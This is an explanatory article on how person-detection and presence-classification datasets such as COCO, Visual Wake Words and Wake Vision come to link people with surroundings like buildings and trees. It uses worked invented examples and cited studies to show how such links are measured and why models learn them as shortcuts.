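# Context Cues and Spurious Correlations in Person Detection Datasets

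## What does it mean for a dataset to link buildings or trees with people?

Engineers usually train programs to recognise people in photographs rather than writing rules by hand. They collect many images, have annotators record what each one shows, and adjust a model (now nearly always a neural network) until its output matches the annotations. These models run in cars, security cameras and small sensors that turn on the lights when somebody walks into a room.

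A dataset links buildings with people if, within that dataset, knowing that a photograph shows a building changes the odds that it shows a person. Photographs of people also show their surroundings, such as a pavement, a kitchen or a tree. If most of the photographs of people in a dataset include a building, a model can get the answer right during training by picking up on either the person or the building, and the annotations don't rule out the second. The link can exist in the dataset whether or not a model uses it.

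### One answer per image, or one box per person

Person presence classification and person detection are different tasks with similar names. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), the paper behind one of the standard image collections, distinguishes classification, which determines only whether an object is present in an image, from detection, which also locates the object, typically with a box around it. For people, classification gives one yes or no for the whole image, while detection finds and boxes every person.

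Not everyone follows this usage. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor et al., 2024) presents a dataset of almost 6 million images for "person detection", but each image has a single person/non-person label. The best test accuracy, 85.72%, is for yes-or-no answers and doesn't involve boxes.

Surroundings can do more damage in a presence classifier than in a detector. A presence classifier can correctly report a person in a street scene using evidence only from the surroundings. A detector must also locate the person, and a box around a shopfront counts as an error. Surroundings can still influence a detector, for instance by making it more confident that an ambiguous shape on the pavement is a person, but they aren't enough on their own for it to place the box correctly.

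Yes-or-no labels are often derived from boxes. COCO's annotators traced each object's outline to produce a mask (the set of pixels the object covers), and a box is the rectangle that encloses the mask. *Visual Wake Words Dataset* (Chowdhery, Warden and colleagues, 2019) turns COCO's boxes into labels for models small enough to run on a microcontroller. An image gets the label 1 if at least one person box covers more than 0.5% of the image. In a 640-by-480 image, that is a box of about 28 by 55 pixels, so a pedestrian across the road may well qualify, but one at the far end of the street won't. This rule labels 47% of the images "person". *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) reports that 54% of COCO images contain a person of any size. The size rule probably explains most of the difference.

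An image whose only people are too small can't have label 1, so it presumably gets label 0, since Chowdhery and colleagues give every image one or the other. Yet they describe label 0 as meaning that the image contains no person. The dataset of Banbury and colleagues, which they derive from Open Images, has a much stricter default for images with box annotations, excluding people who fill less than 5% of the picture. It also doesn't count a painting or other depiction of a person as a person. The label "no person" therefore depends on several decisions about what counts as a person. Some of these decisions also affect which settings get that label, since distant pedestrians presumably appear more often in streets and squares than in living rooms.

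### Things and stuff

Counting how often people appear with buildings requires labels for the buildings, and COCO originally had none. Lin and colleagues annotated only "things", meaning objects whose individual instances are easy to mark, such as a person, a chair or a car. They left out "stuff", meaning materials and regions without clear boundaries, such as sky, street and grass. They noted that stuff provides a good deal of context and suggested labeling it later.

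*COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) adds pixel-level labels for 91 stuff classes to the existing 80 thing classes in all 164,000 images of COCO's 2017 edition. The paper describes things as countable, with a characteristic shape and size. Things also have distinct parts, such as the wheel of a car, whereas any piece of a lawn is still grass. Buildings are hard to classify because they have a shape and houses can be counted, but photographs tend to show a stretch of wall running out of the frame. When the same researchers sorted the nouns in COCO's captions, they classed "building" as stuff, along with "street" and "beach". Trees have their own class under vegetation, alongside moss, bush and grass, so anyone counting trees in COCO-Stuff has to decide whether to include bushes.

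Stuff covered 69.1% of the labelled surface, so the thing labels alone had left most of the image area unlabelled. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, call it essential to have both kinds of label, because stuff classes so often supply the context. With both, researchers can count how many photographs with a person also contain a building.

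The count is somewhat uncertain, though. When three annotators labelled the same 30 images, pairs of them agreed on 73.6% of the labelling on average. They presumably agreed more on whether a building was present than on exactly which pixels it covered, but they could easily disagree about a strip of roof behind a hedge.

### From cue to shortcut

Suppose a city trains a sensor to switch on the lamps along a path when somebody is there, using photographs in which people mostly appear near buildings. The building is a **context cue**, which is something in the image other than the target that carries information about whether the target is present. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) uses "cue" more broadly for whatever a model bases its prediction on, and contrasts the body of a car with the highway behind it. The **intended feature** is what the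 city wants the sensor to respond to, here the visible person.

The link between buildings and the label "person" is a **spurious correlation** if it holds in the training photographs but need not hold along the path. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Under either definition, the correlation is a property of the data and exists before any model is trained. A **shortcut** is a property of a trained model, and the sensor has one if it relies on the building to answer "person". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that a shortcut scores well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. The sensor in this example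 would pass its tests but fail to turn on the lamps for somebody walking through a park.

A **dataset artefact** is a link that comes from how the images were collected. People spend their time around buildings, so any fair sample of the world would link the two. But if the "no person" images in a training set came from an archive of mountain landscapes, the collection process would add to that link. The same survey calls the link already present in the world "world-induced" and the added one "sampling-induced". A real dataset probably contains both, and the annotations don't separate them.

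Keeping the correlation and the shortcut apart is more than tidiness, because each turns up without the other. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of object classes from COCO and built training sets of 2,000 images in which they could set the strength of the link within each pair. For 5 of the 13, pushing the link close to certainty cost the model little or no accuracy on a test where the link was absent. The correlation was there and the model mostly ignored it. The reverse also happened. People appear in 54% of COCO images and in 54% of the images with a toothbrush, so a person carries practically no information about toothbrushes. Yet when the researchers covered up the people, a model trained on all of COCO changed its answer about the toothbrush at least 40% of the time. (Covering part of a picture might upset a model for other reasons, so this second result is somewhat weaker than the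 first.)

The meaning of "spurious" is contested. In statistics it means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers and found that very few used it that way. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do harm. A correlation can meet some of these criteria and not others. The definition above, a link that need not hold where the model ends up working, is closest to the second, so whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model is used. The link between buildings and people may be perfectly stable for a camera fixed on one shopping street, but it isn't for the lamps in the park.

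A cue can also be evidence that the target is absent. In COCO, cats appear in about 4% of all images but only about 1% of those with a necktie, and Plumb and colleagues found that a model had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. Trees could be evidence for people in a dataset with many city parks, or against them in one with many images of empty wilderness, so determining the direction requires counting how often trees and people appear together.

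Links are also stronger in one direction than the other. Going by the same researchers' figures, 99% of COCO images with a tennis racket also contain a person, but only about 5 or 6% of images with a person contain a racket. Finding a racket in an image therefore makes a person almost certain, but the lack of a racket is almost no evidence of whether a person is there.

### Four groups of images

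With one target and one cue, every image falls into one of four groups: both, person only, cue only, or neither. Plumb and colleagues sort images this way. The table shows why this is useful, using an invented dataset and two invented models. The first model follows the rule "person if building" and ignores the people in the image. The second uses the people, but buildings also influence its predictions.

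| Image group | Images | Accuracy of "person if building" | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 100% | 98% |
| Person only | 100 | 0% | 70% |
| Building only | 100 | 0% | 85% |
| Neither | 400 | 100% | 99% |
| All images | 1,000 | 80% | 94.3% |

Half the images contain a person, so always giving the same answer would score 50%, while the building rule scores 80%. One way to measure the strength of the link is to compare how common buildings are in images with people (80%) and in the whole dataset (50%). The difference is 30 percentage points, or 0.6 of the base rate. The same measure gives 0.76 for the real link between ties and people in COCO, so the invented dataset is not extreme.

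The 100 images with only a person are **hard positives** and the 100 with only a building are **hard negatives**. The terms come from Madras and Zemel, for images where the target is present in spite of an unusual context, or absent in spite of a usual one. Their full definition copes with more than one cue. They count a class C as a context cue for a target Y when, over the training images that contain Y, the area of C exceeds the area of Y by more than some threshold on average:

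$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Area}(C)-\mathrm{Area}(Y)\mid Y=1]>\alpha$$

A class that isn't in the image has an area of zero, so C has to appear often with Y as well as take up more room. The definition uses size because large regions tend to be easier to recognise, and a cue that is harder to spot than the target wouldn't help. With α set to 5% of the image, roads are a cue for cars and grass is a cue for cows. A hard positive must contain little or none of every cue, while one prominent cue is enough to make a hard negative. So if trees and buildings are both cues for people, an image of someone standing in a forest belongs to the "person only" group in the building table but isn't a hard positive, because of the trees.

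Two gaps summarise the table. The **recall gap** is the accuracy on "both" minus the accuracy on "person only". The **hallucination gap** is the accuracy on "neither" minus the accuracy on "building only", and it measures how much more often the model reports an absent person when a building is present. The building rule has the largest possible gaps, 100 points each. The second model has a recall gap of 28 points and a hallucination gap of 14, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy of 94.3%. Both gaps would tend to be negative for a cue associated with the absence of people. A gap doesn't quite prove that the model uses the cue, since people photographed away from buildings may be smaller or worse lit.

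We can also use the accuracy for each group to predict a model's overall accuracy in other places, provided the group accuracies stay the same there. If the group sizes were swapped, so that 400 images showed only a person, 400 showed only a building, and the other two groups had 100 images each, the building rule's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, and the second model's from 94.3% to 81.7%.

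False alarms are especially easy to miss in an average. The second model wrongly detects a person in 3.8% of the 500 images without one, but in 15% of those that show a building. *SpurLens* (2025), which applies the same four-way split to language models that accept images, explains that the overall rate is a weighted average in which images with the cue but no target usually have little weight.

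A small gap can also be harmful. In the tennis-racket case, where the person is the cue, Plumb and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy on images of rackets with people and 41.2% on images of rackets without people, a recall gap of 45.4 points. The hallucination gap was only half a point. But COCO has so many images with people and no racket that they accounted for about 40% of the model's errors, even though the model was 99.5% accurate on them.

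Groups in real datasets can also be far more uneven than 400 and 100. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,180 COCO-Stuff training images with skis and a person, and 29 with skis alone. Their test set had 984 images with both and 9 with skis alone, so one image changes the accuracy on skis without people by about 11 percentage points.

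## How do collecting and labelling photographs create such links?

In COCO, skis nearly always appear with a skier because the dataset is made of ordinary photographs, and people mostly photograph skis while somebody is wearing them. Dataset makers also add links through the search terms they use, the places where they mount cameras, the pictures they accept as "no person" and the things they let annotators skip.

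### What people photograph

The pictures in COCO and Open Images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Banbury and colleagues describe internet photographs as typically well lit and properly framed, with a clearly visible subject, and they expect their own dataset to lean heavily towards Europe and North America. A tourist photographs a friend in front of a cathedral but rarely photographs an empty car park at night, which a security camera records for hours. Chowdhery and colleagues point out that a video feed shows nothing of interest most of the time, so the mix of scenes on Flickr is very different from the scenes a sensor will record.

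Mounted cameras cause a different problem, which appears when someone merges datasets from different settings. Banbury and colleagues tested their models on TUD-MotionPairs, a set of images taken from a vehicle, 2,185 with people and 385 without. Presumably nearly all of them show a street. If a street appears in every image, it can't help a model predict which images in that set contain people, and the same is true of trees in footage from an orchard. But suppose someone merges 1,000 street images, 85% of them with a person (the share in TUD-MotionPairs), with 1,000 orchard images, 10% of them with a person. A person appears in 47.5% of the merged images, so the presence of a street raises the probability of a person to 85% and the presence of an orchard lowers it to 10%.

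### COCO's search queries

Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid "iconic" images. An iconic object image shows one large object in the centre, like a typical result of a search for "dog". An iconic scene image shows a place from a standard viewpoint, often without people. To find more cluttered pictures, they searched Flickr for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and found that the results usually contained many other objects too. They also paired objects with 40 types of scene, half indoor and half outdoor, choosing scenes in which their target objects often appeared. They kept at most five photos that the same photographer had taken within a short time. Paid workers then removed the iconic images from grids of 128 candidates. If a pair was too rare, the researchers searched for the single object and filtered the results in the same way.

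The COCO dataset contains 328,000 images, with an average of 3.5 object categories each. Only 10% of the images have a single category, compared with more than 60% in the older ImageNet and PASCAL VOC datasets. Lin and colleagues chose images rich in context to encourage research on objects that are hard to identify without their surroundings.

The same steps change how often things appear together. A search for "dog + car" presumably gives COCO more dogs with cars than a random sample of Flickr would have. The filter may matter more for people and buildings. Throwing out iconic scenes removes views of buildings with nobody in them, and throwing out iconic objects removes portraits against a plain background. These "building only" and "person only" images weaken the link, so removing them strengthens it. If a collection started with 400 images of both, 200 of only a building, 200 of only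 a person and 400 of neither, halving the "building only" and "person only" images would give the invented table of the previous section. The share of building images with a person would rise from 67% to 80%. The real effect on COCO could be smaller or even go the other way, because the filter also removes mountain views that show neither a person nor a building.

### Pictures without people

A presence classifier needs examples of "no person". Visual Wake Words uses the COCO images that it doesn't label "person", which Lin and colleagues collected because they showed other objects, such as a cow, a train or bananas. An occupancy sensor will mostly see empty rooms that nobody would have photographed. A model trained on Visual Wake Words could learn that a prominent cow means "no person", which won't help it recognize that a corridor is empty.

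Wake Vision draws on Open Images, whose labels cover about 9,600 trainable classes, so its person-free images are probably more varied. It also labels paintings and statues of people as "no person", which at least makes it harder for a model to rely on the things that appear around people in photographs, such as furniture and walls.

The best-known warning about choosing negative examples is a story about tanks. In the usual version, researchers trained a neural network for the US Army to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees from photographs of trees alone. It classified the photographs they had held back perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

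The story of a neural network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks is probably untrue. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) traces it to a 1992 article that already called it a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days, while in others the network relied on the time of day or the way the film was developed. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls suggesting after a talk in Los Angeles that the network had only picked up on the weather. A real tank-recognition project from the early 1960s reported no such failure, and its preparatory work used a filter that removed overall brightness. The story is therefore no evidence of how often such failures occur, though photographing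 the positives and negatives on different days would certainly create a link.

### From boxes to yes or no

The rule that turns boxes into yes-or-no labels affects which of the four groups an image falls into. The main choice is how large a person must appear to count. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a set of standard tests for very small models, uses the Visual Wake Words task but raises the minimum from 0.5% of the image area to 2.5%. The box sizes below assume a person twice as tall as wide in a 640-by-480 image.

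| Dataset | Smallest person that counts | As a box, in pixels | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Wake Words | 0.5% of the image | 28 by 55 | about 115,000, plus 8,000 for evaluation |
| MLPerf Tiny's version | 2.5% | 62 by 124 | from the same COCO images |
| Wake Vision (Quality) | 5% | 88 by 175 | 1,248,230 for training |
| Wake Vision (Large) | no size rule, as the labels have no boxes | – | 5,760,428 for training |

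Both Wake Vision training sets contain equal numbers of "person" and "no person" images, and so do the validation set of 18,582 images and the test set of 55,762 images that they share.

The code that builds Visual Wake Words, published by the software project TensorFlow (2019), keeps pictures whose only people are too small for the dataset's size rule and labels them 0 ("no person"), although Banbury and colleagues write that the dataset left them out. The code also applies the rule to the area COCO records for each annotation, which is the area of the person's outline, so the box around the person has to be rather larger than the paper's rule implies. If the size rule explains the whole gap between the 54% of COCO images that contain a person and the 47% labelled "person", about 13% of the "no person" images do have somebody in them. These images may also account for many of the label errors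 in Visual Wake Words, which Banbury and colleagues put at 7.8% after checking 500 images by hand.

Many of these pictures presumably show a square, a beach or a long street. Visual Wake Words labels a square with distant pedestrians as "building, no person", which weakens the measured link between buildings and people but also trains models to ignore small figures. Wake Vision's filter removes pictures with distant people, so the street pictures that remain tend to show either somebody close to the camera or nobody. This stricter rule makes models worse at detecting small figures. On test images where the person fills less than 10% of the picture, models trained on Wake Vision had an F1 score (which combines missed people and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.59, against 0.67 for models trained on Visual Wake Words. Banbury and colleagues also tried the 0.5% rule, but it hurt accuracy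 disproportionately in other settings.

### What annotators leave out

People describing a photograph don't list everything in it. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 kinds of object. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared, and for many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. A writer may also mention a bicycle in one photograph and ignore it in another, depending on what else is in the picture. People rarely mention expected details, such as a banana being yellow.

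Suppose someone counted buildings in the invented dataset from captions or tags, and the people who wrote these noted every building in scenes without people but only half of those behind a person. Two hundred images would move from "both" to "person only". The share of "building" images with a person would fall from 80% to 67%, and the share of other images with a person would rise from 20% to 43%. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 24, although the photographs would be unchanged and would still show a model every building.

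Misra and colleagues tried to separate what is in a picture from what people bother to mention. For each word, their model estimates whether the thing is visible (*z*) and, given that, whether a person would write it down (*y*):

$$h(y\mid I)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} r(y\mid z,I)\,v(z\mid I)$$

Here *I* is the image, *v* is the estimate of visibility and *r* is the estimate of whether someone would mention the object. The captions give only *y*, so the model has to infer *z*. When tested on COCO's object labels, the model raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking images by whether they contain an object, from 63.7 to 66.8. Training directly on the object labels gave 76.3, so most of the loss in precision from using captions remained.

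COCO's object labels avoid much of this because annotators had to look for every category. Lin and colleagues showed each image to eight workers and counted a category as present if any of them marked it, leaving later stages to remove mistakes. If each worker has a 50% chance of noticing an object, all eight miss it about 0.4% of the time. This assumes that workers miss objects independently, which seems optimistic for a person half hidden behind a van. The labels did have gaps, and *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) presents near-exhaustive annotations for the same 80 categories, some of them taken from another dataset and from models trained on it. Missing a person changes an image's yes-or-no label only if nobody else in the image was labelled, as with a lone hiker.

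In Open Images, software proposes labels for each image and people then check many of them, so an object the software misses will probably stay unlabelled. If the software finds people more easily in familiar settings, it will mostly miss people in unusual ones, and those pictures may end up labelled "no person". The labelling would then strengthen the link between people and their usual surroundings. Banbury and colleagues don't test for this pattern, but they do report label error rates from hand-checked samples of 500 images. The rate was 15.2% for the Large training set, which accepts unverified labels if the software is confident enough, and 6.8% for the Quality set. It was 2.2% for the validation and test images, after three paid workers had looked at each one.

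### Measuring the link

With reliable labels, measuring a link is mostly counting. In the invented dataset 500 images show a building, 400 of them with a person, and another 500 show no building, 100 of them with a person:

$$P(\text{person}\mid\text{building})=\frac{400}{500}=0.8\qquad P(\text{person}\mid\text{no building})=\frac{100}{500}=0.2$$

The difference is 0.6. It would be 0 without a link, 1 if people and buildings always came together, and negative if buildings were evidence against people. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead compares how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance:

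$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{P(\text{person and building})}{P(\text{person})\,P(\text{building})}=\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5\times 0.5}=\log_2 1.6\approx 0.68\text{ bits}$$

PMI is the same in both directions, about 0.87 bits for people and tennis rackets, so it doesn't show how much stronger the link is in one direction than in the other. Because 54% of COCO images contain a person, no cue can have a PMI with "person" above 0.89 bits. An object that appears in only three images, all with people, reaches that maximum, so the counts are worth reporting alongside PMI.

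Both measures depend on how common people are. Suppose people appear in only 10% of a sensor's frames, and buildings still appear in 80% of frames with people and 20% of those without. The chance that a frame with a building contains a person falls from 80% to 31%, and without a building it is 3%. The difference falls from 0.6 to 0.28, while PMI rises from 0.68 to 1.62 bits. A model that learned from a balanced dataset that a building makes a person 80% likely would raise many false alarms here.

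Cues also overlap. Streets often have trees, so we can add trees to 80% of the invented dataset's images with a building and 20% of those without, whether or not the image shows a person.

| Surroundings | Images | With a person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and tree | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Building, no tree | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Tree, no building | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Neither | 400 | 80 | 20% |

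Once we know whether an image contains a building, trees don't help predict whether it contains a person. Among images with a building, 80% contain a person, with or without a tree. Among images without a building, 20% do, again regardless of trees. Trees look like a fairly good cue only when counted alone, where 68% of images with a tree contain a person, compared with 32% of images without a tree. Balancing the dataset so that trees are equally common in images with and without people would still leave most of the building link in place.

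The opposite can happen too. Suppose a dataset has four equal groups of images: those with a building and a tree, only a tree, only a building, and neither. People appear in 80% of the first group, 20% of the second, and 50% of the other two. Half the images with a tree contain a person, and so do half of those without, so both measures give zero for trees. Yet a tree next to a building makes a person more likely, and a tree on its own makes one less likely. This could happen in a dataset that includes both city parks and wilderness, and checking one cue at a time would miss it.

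COCO-Stuff has the labels needed to count how often people share an image with buildings or trees, but Caesar and colleagues analysed position and give no table of these counts. For each region of a class, they recorded which other classes surrounded it at every distance and angle. Roads, for example, tend to have people on both sides. They then measured how unpredictable each class's surroundings were. Person, wood and metal had the most varied surroundings, while snowboards, which always appear in the middle of snow, had some of the least varied. Buildings are therefore probably a weaker cue for people in COCO than snow is for snowboards, though they could still change the probability that a person is present quite a bit.

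### Choosing photographs to set the link

The same labels let researchers build a dataset with whatever strength of link they want, without changing a pixel. They sort real photographs into the four groups and decide how many to take from each. For *N* images, half with a person and half with a building, and a chosen value *s* for P(person | building), the numbers are:

$$\text{both}=\text{neither}=\frac{sN}{2}\qquad\text{person only}=\text{building only}=\frac{(1-s)N}{2}$$

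With 1,000 images, *s* = 0.5 gives 250 in each group and no link, *s* = 0.8 gives the invented table, and *s* = 0.95 gives 475, 25, 25 and 475. Training sets with different values of *s* contain the same number of people and the same number of buildings, so neither total can explain a difference between models trained on them. The approach can also be used with cues other than buildings. Madras and Zemel count 171 yes-or-no presence tasks in COCO-Stuff, one for each labelled class, although their own method for picking cues relies on area rather than on counts alone.

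The rarest group limits the size of a balanced dataset. Kim, Zhang and colleagues found only 29 training images with skis and no person, so a dataset with four equal groups, and therefore no link between skis and people, could have at most 116 images. Labelling mistakes also matter most in the rare groups. If annotators overlook the building in 2% of the 400 images with both a person and a building, 8 images will be wrongly labelled "person only", and a model can classify them correctly by using the building.

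Selecting photographs by one cue also selects for other properties that occur with it. Photographs of people without buildings may show kitchens or ski slopes, and the people in them may be closer to the camera. Making buildings equally common in photographs with and without people doesn't equalize the size of the people or the number of trees across the groups. Researchers can check labelled properties and match the groups on some of them, but each extra condition leaves fewer photographs to choose from.

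### Links that have no label

Some links don't involve a nameable object. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to tell COCO and Open Images photographs of people labelled "female" from those of people labelled "male", then removed more and more of the picture. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, where guessing scores 50%. In the most extreme test, a classifier given only each photograph's average red, green and blue values reached 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on Open Images. The researchers' explanation is that many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups of people with generally lighter skin.

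The classifier's AUC on COCO was 93.4% with whole images and still 70.8% when a black rectangle covered the person. The rectangle carries some information, because women fill more of the picture on average, but its shape and position alone gave only 58.0%, so the background must have supplied much of the rest. On Open Images, the AUC was about 63% with the rectangle and background and 60 to 62% with the rectangle alone, so the rectangle may account for most of what the classifier found there. A list of which of COCO's 80 object types were in the picture gave 75.4%, and even ten types picked at random gave 58.0%.

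These results concern gender labels, which came from captions or annotators' impressions, and every image contained a person, so they don't show that average colour separates pictures with people from pictures without. Counting buildings and trees couldn't rule that out, but the three-number test is easy to repeat with "person" and "no person" as the labels because it needs no annotation of the surroundings.

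## Why would a model learn the surroundings instead of the person?

Training rewards a model for being right on average, regardless of which part of the picture it relies on. After each batch of images, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, this kind of learning picks up any feature that reliably distinguishes the labels in the dataset.

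In the invented dataset, half of the 1,000 images contain a person. A model that can't recognise anything yet does best by answering "50%" every time. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which here averages ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model learns only to recognise buildings, it can answer "80%" when it finds one and "20%" when it doesn't, and its average loss becomes

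$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50$$

Recognising buildings therefore removes more than a quarter of the loss before the model has learned anything about people. Recognising every person with certainty would bring the loss to zero, so recognising buildings could not reduce it further. How close a model gets to that depends on how strongly buildings predict people, how easy buildings are to learn compared with people, and whether any training photographs show one without the other.

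### How strongly the cue predicts the label

Suppose a photograph contains a dark smudge that, judged on its own, has a 25% chance of being a person, which is odds of 1 to 3. In the invented dataset, buildings are four times as common in images with a person (80%) as in images without one (20%), so a building multiplies the odds by 4:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{odds from the smudge}\times\frac{P(\text{building}\mid\text{person})}{P(\text{building}\mid\text{no person})}$$

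The odds become 4 to 3, or 57%. Without a building, the odds are divided by 4 and the probability drops to 8%. The calculation assumes that the building and the visual evidence are independent given the label, so people near buildings are as easy to see as other people. Real photographs probably violate this assumption, since pedestrians in a street tend to look smaller than people at a kitchen table.

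| Evidence from the figure alone | With a building | Without a building | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 57% | 8% | 49 |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 75% | 92% | 43% | 49 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 3.6 |

An optimal predictor therefore uses context most when the person is unclear and hardly at all when the person is clearly visible. If it reports a person whenever the probability is above 50%, it needs visual evidence of just over 20% next to a building and just over 80% elsewhere. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) also note that some reliance on a correlated cue can be optimal, and they count only the reliance beyond that as bias. "Optimal" here means optimal for images like the training images, which doesn't settle whether a detector should use context this way.

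A stronger link between buildings and people makes the multiplier much larger. If a building appears in 95% of images with a person and 5% of images without one, seeing a building multiplies the odds of a person by 19. A smudge with a 25% chance of being a person then has an 86% chance if the image shows a building and under 2% if it doesn't.

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, compared these two extremes, no link (0.5) and a strong link (0.95), in segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. They used COCO-Stuff labels to sort COCO photographs of cats and dogs into indoor and outdoor scenes, then built two training sets of 1,668 images each. The balanced set had 417 images of each animal in each setting. The other had 792 cats indoors, 792 dogs outdoors, and only 42 images each of cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The test set had 125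 images of each combination.

The strong link is close to what COCO already contains. Of the cat photographs, 71% were clearly indoors and 5% clearly outdoors, while 5% of the dog photographs were clearly indoors and 88% clearly outdoors.

The researchers measured the share of an animal's pixels that a model assigned to the other animal. With a standard network, ResNet-50, and a standard loss, that share rose from 8.4% with balanced training to 11.6% with the strong link. With a newer transformer-based network, it rose only from 2.5% to 3.3%. It rose in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and fell in the other two. In a parallel test with land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the share rose in all eight, for example from 5.7% to 12.6% with ResNet-50. The share of bird pixels that this model mistook for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%,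 so most of the added errors came from confusing the two kinds of bird.

So a strong link changes what a model learns, but in real photographs the effect was fairly small, and the better network was less affected. Cats and dogs also look more alike than a person and an empty street do, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for people.

### How easy the cue is to pick up

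A model can rely on a cue even when the cue predicts the label less well than the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues separate *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They built each artificial example from two hidden numbers. The sign of the "core" number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the "shortcut" number matched it no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution.

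When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers, and purely linear models had little of it.

The same researchers derived a rule for a simple network with one hidden layer. If *a* is a feature's availability and *μ* measures how far its values shift with the label, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

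$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2$$

In their setup, a feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a *μ* of 0.84. The model therefore relies more on the weaker feature once that feature is about 1.5 times as available. This would roughly apply to a building that is right 80% of the time competing with visual evidence of a person that is right 90% of the time. The derivation uses several approximations, though, and gives the direction of the bias rather than its size.

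In images, availability seems to depend partly on area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 network relied on it too much, even when its colour was less predictive. They then trained networks on pictures of birds against land or water, where the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they strengthened the link between label and background, accuracy on mismatched pictures dropped much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on those pictures.

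Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, look at how fast networks learn each feature. They use an approximation in which the network's error splits into independent parts, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate λ:

$$\text{error remaining at time }t=e^{-\eta\lambda t}\times\text{initial error}$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. If λ were four times as large for the building part as for the person part, 94% of the building part would be gone by the time half of the person part was gone.

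The head start doesn't explain why the bias lasts, since all the parts eventually shrink to nothing. Lim and colleagues trace the lasting bias to the number of images in each group and how much those images vary. In a simplified linear model where the groups have nothing in common, the weight on a group's typical appearance is

$$w=\frac{\pi m}{v+\pi m^2}$$

where *π* is the group's share of the images, *m* is the strength of its typical pattern and *v* is the average variation within groups. Setting *m* and *v* to 1, the group "both" in the invented dataset (40% of images) gets a weight of 0.29, and "person only" (10%) gets 0.09. Without any variation within groups, the two weights would be equal. Photographs of people vary enormously, so the rare groups can end up with much less influence on the model even after long training.

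Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on the bird pictures and on photographs of celebrities' faces. They worked out by hand what rule each network had learned. By a measure based on the same theory, each rule was easier for the network to learn than the intended labels. Since they chose the rules by looking at the network's predictions, this is weaker evidence than an experiment that sets availability in advance.

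### Whether any photograph separates the two

In the invented dataset, 200 images show only a person or only a building, and the rule "person if building" gets all of them wrong. If we replace those images so that the dataset has 500 images with both and 500 with neither, the rule gets every image right, and so does a model that recognises people. We can then no longer tell from the labels which rule the designers intended.

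A model can learn the surroundings instead of the person because of **underspecification**, which Mucsányi and colleagues define as a setting in which several features would each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) link this problem to the trustworthiness of the whole field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Adding another million images that contain both the person and the usual surroundings, or neither, wouldn't help, and neither would testing on images from the same source. Mucsányi and colleagues add that someone who picked the task after training could always make the model fail by choosing the feature it hadn't learned.

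Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. People would sort the pictures by shape, but nothing in the training set favoured that. Geirhos and colleagues say the network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, couldn't have used location in this way.

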